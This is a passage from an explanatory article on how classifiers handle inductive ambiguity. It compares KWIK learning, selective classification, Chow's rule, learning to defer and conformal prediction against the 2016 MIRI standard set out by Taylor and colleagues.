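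Label ambiguity slows learning because a single label no longer refutes a hypothesis. Suppose one rule gives a certain kind of blurred photograph a 60% chance of being a cat and another gives it 80%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, implies that after 185 labels the observed share of cats will be within 10 points of the true share with at least 95% probability, which is enough to choose between the rules. In the talk MIRI published, Taylor explains that a learner can still succeed in this setting with high probability if it considers only a few hypotheses, or only simple linear rules with few dimensions.

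*Knowing When to Quit* describes a similar result for selective classification. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that, with noiseless labels and a finite set of hypotheses, a selective classifier can be right on every input it answers, while the share it answers approaches 100% as the training set grows. That share is measured on inputs like the training examples, whereas KWIK learning also limits how many questions the learner asks about unfamiliar inputs.

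### When no hypothesis is correct

The KWIK guarantee fails if the true rule is missing from the set. Suppose the learner considers only two rules, one based on the brightness of the sky and the other on the sharpness of the shadows. Both classify an American tank in sunshine as Soviet, so the learner gives that answer without asking for the label. Because it receives labels only when it asks, it may never discover the mistake. Ensembles fail in the same way when all their members have learned the same shortcut.

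Nobody can list all the rules that a neural network's parameters could represent and eliminate them one by one. Training five or ten networks gives a manageable set, but there is no guarantee that any of them is correct. Taylor and colleagues wanted a learner that would detect when none of its hypotheses fits the world well and flag its predictions as unreliable.

In 2011, Szita and Szepesvári proposed a version of KWIK that allows for some cases in which no hypothesis is correct. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear rules. If the number of labels doubled with each dimension, a rule with 30 dimensions could require about a billion. Image classifiers work in far more than 30 dimensions, so this version is impractical for them.

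MIRI's text of the talk lists later notes on the problem by Taylor, Ryan Carey and Paul Christiano. Two of them, *Learning with Catastrophes* and *Adversarial Bandit Learning with Catastrophes*, focus on catastrophic mistakes. This is a natural way to relax the requirement, since a learner's hypothesis may not need to be right about everything if it is right about the worst outcomes.

### The cost of asking

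A learner that can choose which pictures to have labeled needs far fewer labels. With 1,000 possible brightness cutoffs, an active learner can ask for the label of a picture in the middle of the range, discard half the cutoffs and repeat. It finds the right cutoff after about ten labels instead of as many as 999. But an active learner needs a supply of suitable pictures to choose from, and a KWIK learner has to respond to whatever arrives.

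People can also choose the examples. Taylor and colleagues describe 2016 work by Beygelzimer and colleagues in which the learner outputs a proposed rule and a person responds with a counterexample. In some cases, this speeds up learning exponentially. A person who saw the rule "bright means Soviet" could immediately supply a photo of an American tank in sunshine. But the person has to understand the rule, and a neural network's rule may have no readable description.

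These calculations assume that the person who receives a declined case answers it correctly. Khurana and colleagues point out that most work on declining similarly assumes that whoever receives the case is reliably more accurate than the classifier. A related field, learning to defer, also models what the expert knows, so the system can refer only the inputs on which the expert is likely to do better.

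The assumption fails for many inputs with ambiguous labels. Suppose the goal is to predict what another person would call the blurred photograph, with a loss of 1 for an error and 0.1 for a referral. Answering "cat" is wrong 40% of the time, so its expected loss is 0.40. Two randomly chosen people disagree 48% of the time, so referring the photograph to one person has an expected loss of 0.58, including the 0.1 for the referral. A classifier following Chow's rule would refer the photograph, even though asking one person increases the expected loss. Asking helps if the person can get more information, such as a sharper photograph or a biopsy, or has the authority to decide. For the lion, one label from someone who knows the animal is enough.

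Rabanser and Papernot cite evidence that selective classifiers may decline more often for some groups of people than for others. They also warn that an institution could use a classifier's uncertainty as an excuse to turn away people it would rather not serve.

### Comparison with the 2016 standard

Taylor and colleagues asked for systems that make no significant mistakes after a certain period. The table compares this with what each design allows when its assumptions hold:

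| Design | Required assumption | Errors allowed per million |
|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule with a threshold of 90% | Stated probabilities are the true ones | Up to 100,000 wrong answers |
| Threshold with no mistakes in 3,000 test answers | New inputs come from the same source as the test | Up to 1,000 wrong answers, with 95% confidence |
| Conformal prediction with a target of 95% | Calibration examples and new inputs are exchangeable | About 50,000 sets without the true label |
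| KWIK elimination | Labels are noiseless and one hypothesis is correct | None |

Of these designs, only KWIK learning meets the standard, and it exceeds it by allowing no mistakes even at the start. Its guarantee is also the only one that covers inputs unlike the training data, which inductive ambiguity requires. However, it assumes that the set of hypotheses contains the right one, and this assumption is the hardest to check. A developer can make calibration examples roughly exchangeable by sampling them carefully, but has no comparable way to ensure that the right hypothesis is in the set.

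Thresholds and conformal prediction are now practical for neural networks, and a stricter threshold or target reduces errors. But testing cannot guarantee an error rate of zero. Three million correct test answers in a row would establish with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a million. That bound would apply only to inputs from the same source as the test, so a classifier tested on house cats and dogs could still misclassify every lion.
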